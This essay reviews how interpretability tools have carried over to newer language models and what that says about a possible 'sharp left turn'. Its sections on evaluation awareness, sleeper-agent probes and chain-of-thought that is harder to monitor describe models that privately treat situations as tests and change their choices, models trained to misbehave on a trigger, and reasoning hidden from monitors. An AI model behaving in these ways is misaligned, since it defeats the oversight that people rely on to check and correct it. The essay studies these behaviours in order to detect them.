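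### Nanda's change of strategy

Nanda's scepticism in 2026 came after he changed his mind about what interpretability can achieve. His early 2022 list of uses for it ranged from modest to very ambitious. It included auditing a model for signs of deception, giving it feedback on its reasoning during training, and learning general principles that help researchers predict future systems. He also argued that interpretability could be a force-multiplier for other alignment research, the role Soares expected it to play. Many of these uses do not require people to understand a model completely, so they could be valuable even if Soares's three conditions never held.

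By 2025 Nanda was leading the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had given up his hope that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In his interview with Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. He thought networks had turned out to be too messy, and he could not see people understanding enough of one to give robust guarantees about its behaviour.

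That December, Nanda and colleagues (2025) formally announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well. They choose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. They also use methods that involve no reverse-engineering. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested. There, the simple method of adding a chosen direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour had worked better than more complex methods.

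Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved the same way. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that people can no longer rely as much on what models write down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. More of the reasoning that people want to check can therefore be found only with tools that examine a model's internals.

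Nanda and Soares now agree that current methods are unlikely to produce a complete understanding of an AGI, and both support interpretability as an aid to other safety work. But Soares wanted researchers to be more ambitious, because he thought only a deep understanding would let people rebuild an AGI in time, while Nanda wants them to work on problems where they can tell whether they are succeeding.

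The case for Nanda's approach is that researchers can easily fool themselves about whether they understand a network, and a practical proxy task exposes their mistakes. If AGI develops gradually from current models, researchers can also keep adapting their tools, and each generation of trusted models may help them examine the next. But a proxy task tests a tool on today's models. Good results cannot show that the tool would still work after a sharp left turn, so they give little reassurance to someone who already expects one.

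A critic of the new strategy made a related complaint in the comments on the team's post. Another commenter summarised it as the claim that the AI safety community does not try to understand intelligence at a fundamental level, or to solve alignment for AI smarter than people. A defender of the team replied that much of its work could solve misalignment, though people might not be able to know this in advance.

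## What has carried over from older models to newer ones

Nobody can yet try interpretability tools on an AI that has taken a sharp left turn. But language models have become far more capable since Soares wrote in 2022, and researchers have applied many of their older tools and ideas to the newer models. Their results show how well methods, tools fitted to a particular model, and findings carry over during ordinary progress.

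### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic tried sparse autoencoders first on a toy model and then on a commercial one. An autoencoder converts a model's activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, none of them negative, and uses the list to build a copy *x̂* of the original activations. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

Here ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the error in the copy, and λ Σ *f*ᵢ is a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input, which makes each feature more likely to represent a single concept.

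In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted about 4,000 features from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. Some of the features were for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

A year later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. But the autoencoder missed many concepts. For example, Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

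These results changed at least one critic's mind. Charbel-Raphaël (2023) had argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that the field was doing little to make AI safer. In a later review of the essay, he admitted he had been too confident, because autoencoders worked much better than he expected. The autoencoders' copies of the activations captured about 65% of the variance, however, and he thought a model rebuilt from them would be very poor.

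In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues moved from studying single features to tracing chains of them. They trained a replacement for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features that imitate the calculations in its layers, and used it to graph which features influenced which others on a given prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They checked this by swapping the Texas features for California ones inside the original model, which then answered Sacramento.

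The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they believed they had captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

So the basic idea still worked after a very large increase in scale, though researchers had to redesign the tool. But Soares asked for tools that work on "fairly difficult concepts", and Texas is an easy one. Success on a quarter of prompts is also far from the guarantee that Wentworth wanted.

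### Readings from a 2026 model

Anthropic used interpretability tools for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document it published with the model in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from an automated safety test. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model privately treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the readings link the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made.

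Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Anthropic's tools therefore still produce readings on its most capable public model. Checking those readings is harder, because nobody has an independent record of when Mythos 5.2 believed it was being tested. The increase could mean that newer models are more suspicious, or that the tools have become better at detecting suspicion. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

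Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also cites the company's experience with older models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. The report's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If that happened, experience with older models would be a poor guide to newer ones, which is close to Soares's worry.

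### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

An interpretability tool fitted to a model can fail even when the model stays the same. Researchers usually study a simplified version of a network, because the full one has too many numbers to follow. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the simplified version still matches the original on new kinds of input.

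Researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sentences made only of brackets, which came in 20 types and were nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket. This depends on a simple rule, so the researchers could control exactly how the test sentences differed from the training sentences.

They then simplified the layer that looks back for the matching opening bracket. In one version, they kept only the few directions in which the layer's internal representations vary most. In another, they made the layer attend to a single earlier bracket instead of several.

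| Test sentences | Accuracy of the original | Version with few directions | Version with single-bracket attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket structures | 100% | Nearly always agrees with the original | Faithful |
| Unfamiliar structures | Almost 100% | Departs considerably from the original | Faithful |
| Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% | Less faithful than on familiar structures | Slightly more accurate than the original |

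On familiar structures, four directions were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's predictions. Someone who tested only those structures would have thought they understood the model, but they would have underestimated how well it handled unfamiliar ones. That is the more dangerous mistake if the question is what an AI can do. The version with single-bracket attention passed more of the tests, but it made the model look better at unfamiliar structures than it was.

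Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on more deeply nested code and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were bigger where a prediction depended on a precise rule, and smaller where many nearby clues pointed to the answer.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the new inputs differed only modestly from the old ones. But Soares expects an AGI to do its most important work in situations very unlike its training data, where this kind of error would presumably be larger.

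### Probes against autoencoders

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more practical test in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. An ordinary probe, trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe restricted to about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority.

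Nanda, who leads the team, thought the size of the gap meant that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concept, unless harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model. His other reasons for the decision were that autoencoders had failed at further practical tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and that their few successes seemed contrived.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment was a poor test of autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a probe work on unfamiliar prompts. If the results showed a limit, he thought it was a limit of interpretability in general. He does not count a probe as interpretability when researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it has found, so in his view ordinary machine learning had outperformed the autoencoders.

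The plain probe's success is encouraging for the hope that tools will carry over, but the probe needed labelled examples. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where no such examples exist. In earlier work, he and his colleagues trained a classifier to guess people's professions from short biographies, using data in which profession was correlated with gender. They then looked through the features the classifier relied on and removed those about gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Marks later acknowledged that deleting certain words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought. It also helped that his team already knew what gender was and so could recognise features about it.

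A 2024 experiment at Anthropic, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, needed even less data. The researchers used models that colleagues had trained to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared. They built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it answers yes and when it answers no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They gave it no examples of the bad behaviour. Given one prompt that led to misbehaviour and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time.

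Charbel-Raphaël found this result very surprising, but wanted to know whether such a probe would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He also pointed out that if researchers fit an autoencoder to such a model using only inputs without the trigger, they won't find a deception feature, so they would have to know where to look before building the tool.

Fitted tools can also keep working after some further training of the model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) fitted autoencoders to base language models, then applied them to the chatbots trained from those models. This worked well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model but badly for Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more. Chatbot training adds much less ability than the turn Soares predicts would.

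### Features that recur in different models

If different networks learn the same features, findings about one model should hold for others. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in all of the copies. In 2023 experiments on one-layer models, Bricken and colleagues found that features from two separately trained models matched each other more closely than neurons did.

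This supports the idea that networks converge on useful concepts, which Wentworth's programme depends on. But the matching models had the same design and about the same ability. Lindsey and colleagues compared models of different strength and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. Its concepts were more general, as Olah's curve would predict for models below human level.

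Models that reason at length before answering are a harder case because their makers train them to do something earlier models rarely did. One of their new behaviors is backtracking, in which a model stops, flags an apparent mistake and tries another approach. Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated where backtracking comes from in a reasoning model built from Llama 3.1 8B.

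Researchers found a direction in the activations of the original Llama. Adding it to the activations of a reasoning model trained from that Llama made the reasoning model backtrack more, but adding it to the original Llama did not cause backtracking. So the reasoning training had repurposed a representation that the original model already had.

The result is encouraging for people who want to interpret the reasoning model, because part of what they need was already visible in its predecessor, but less encouraging for anyone who hoped to predict the reasoning model's behavior by studying the predecessor.

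### Can interpretability predict future systems?

In his 2023 essay, Charbel-Raphaël claimed that interpretability is not a good predictor of future systems. When he reviewed the essay, he was more than 90% confident that he had been right, and he knew of no case in which interpretability had reliably predicted a later system. He was less sure about several of his other claims, including that auditing models for deception with interpretability was out of reach, which he now considered a little too strong.

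Richard Ngo disagreed with the essay's whole way of reasoning. He wrote that big breakthroughs create possibilities people can hardly imagine beforehand, and asked readers to picture Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical uses. He considered interpretability the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, which he thought was reason enough to pursue it. He cited superposition and induction heads as examples of fundamental discoveries.

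Charbel-Raphaël answered that this argument proves too much, because people could use it to defend any line of research, and that they still have to look at each one's particular difficulties.

Ngo gives a good reason to keep doing interpretability research, but he does not answer the narrower claim about prediction. His examples also took a long time to become useful. People needed decades to find most of the uses of electricity, and Soares expects far less time between the first AGI and disaster.

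### Has anything like a sharp left turn happened since 2022?

Soares gave some idea of what a turn would look like from outside. He wrote that the record of what animals could do became "sharply kinked" when humans appeared. People soon used machines to beat every other species at airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. A similar kink in measurements of AI would be a sign that he was right.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements. It measures task length by how long a skilled person needs, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on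 new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. The growth is steady, with no single model far above the trend, but even steady growth can leave too little time for interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team now plans 18 months ahead. In that time the horizon would double five times, so a tool designed for today's models would have to work on models with a horizon 32 times as long.

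A jump on METR's chart need not be an equally large jump in ability. METR assumes that multiplying the time a task takes a human by a given factor always makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

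METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress has also been uneven, whereas Soares predicted a broad gain. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

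There is one sign that progress has sped up. In October 2026, METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), who summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

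Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of the pace is a much smaller change than the one from chimpanzees to humans. However, Soares named recursive self-improvement as one way a turn could happen, and that looks more realistic now than it did in 2022. METR's measurements also cover only half of his prediction, because they track what models can do and not whether their alignment keeps up.

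### Why success so far is only indirect evidence

Under Soares's model, tools should keep working reasonably well until the turn, so their success up to now does little to distinguish his view from a more optimistic one. A small calculation makes this clear. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence that a sharp left turn lies ahead, which was Ngo's rough figure for Soares's view. Suppose also that they think tools had a 90% chance of surviving the last few generations if no turn is coming, and 80% if one is. These last two numbers are invented. After seeing the tools survive, their credence should be

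(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

The evidence moves them from 20% to 18%. If they thought survival equally likely in both cases, it would not move them at all.

In 2022, Soares named in advance some of the evidence he would dismiss. He did not think it mattered much that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer any others. He wrote that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this does not make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of reproductive fitness.

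Soares did not mention interpretability there, but the same reply could be made about a probe that catches deception in today's models. A full superintelligence that had not taken a turn would convince him, though he noted that this evidence would come too late to change what he worked on.

Interpretability might also provide some of the technical understanding of intelligence that Soares said could change his mind. If researchers could explain how a model's general skills work, they could check whether those skills share the simple logical structure he expects. This would be better evidence about the turn than finding that probes work on another generation of models, but it would require a much deeper understanding than anyone has now.

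One experiment bears more directly on whether people can read concepts they lack. Schut and colleagues (2023) searched the internals of AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human, for ideas that human players did not have. They taught these ideas to four grandmasters by showing them example positions, and the grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. Charbel-Raphaël thinks the work is very cool but closer to a detailed study of behaviour, with some help from the internals.

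Still, the experiment counts against the simplest reading of the brain-scanning story, in which people cannot understand a concept they do not already have. But chess made the researchers' work much easier, because its rules are fixed and they could check each idea against AlphaZero's play. They also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, which excluded those that were hardest to teach.
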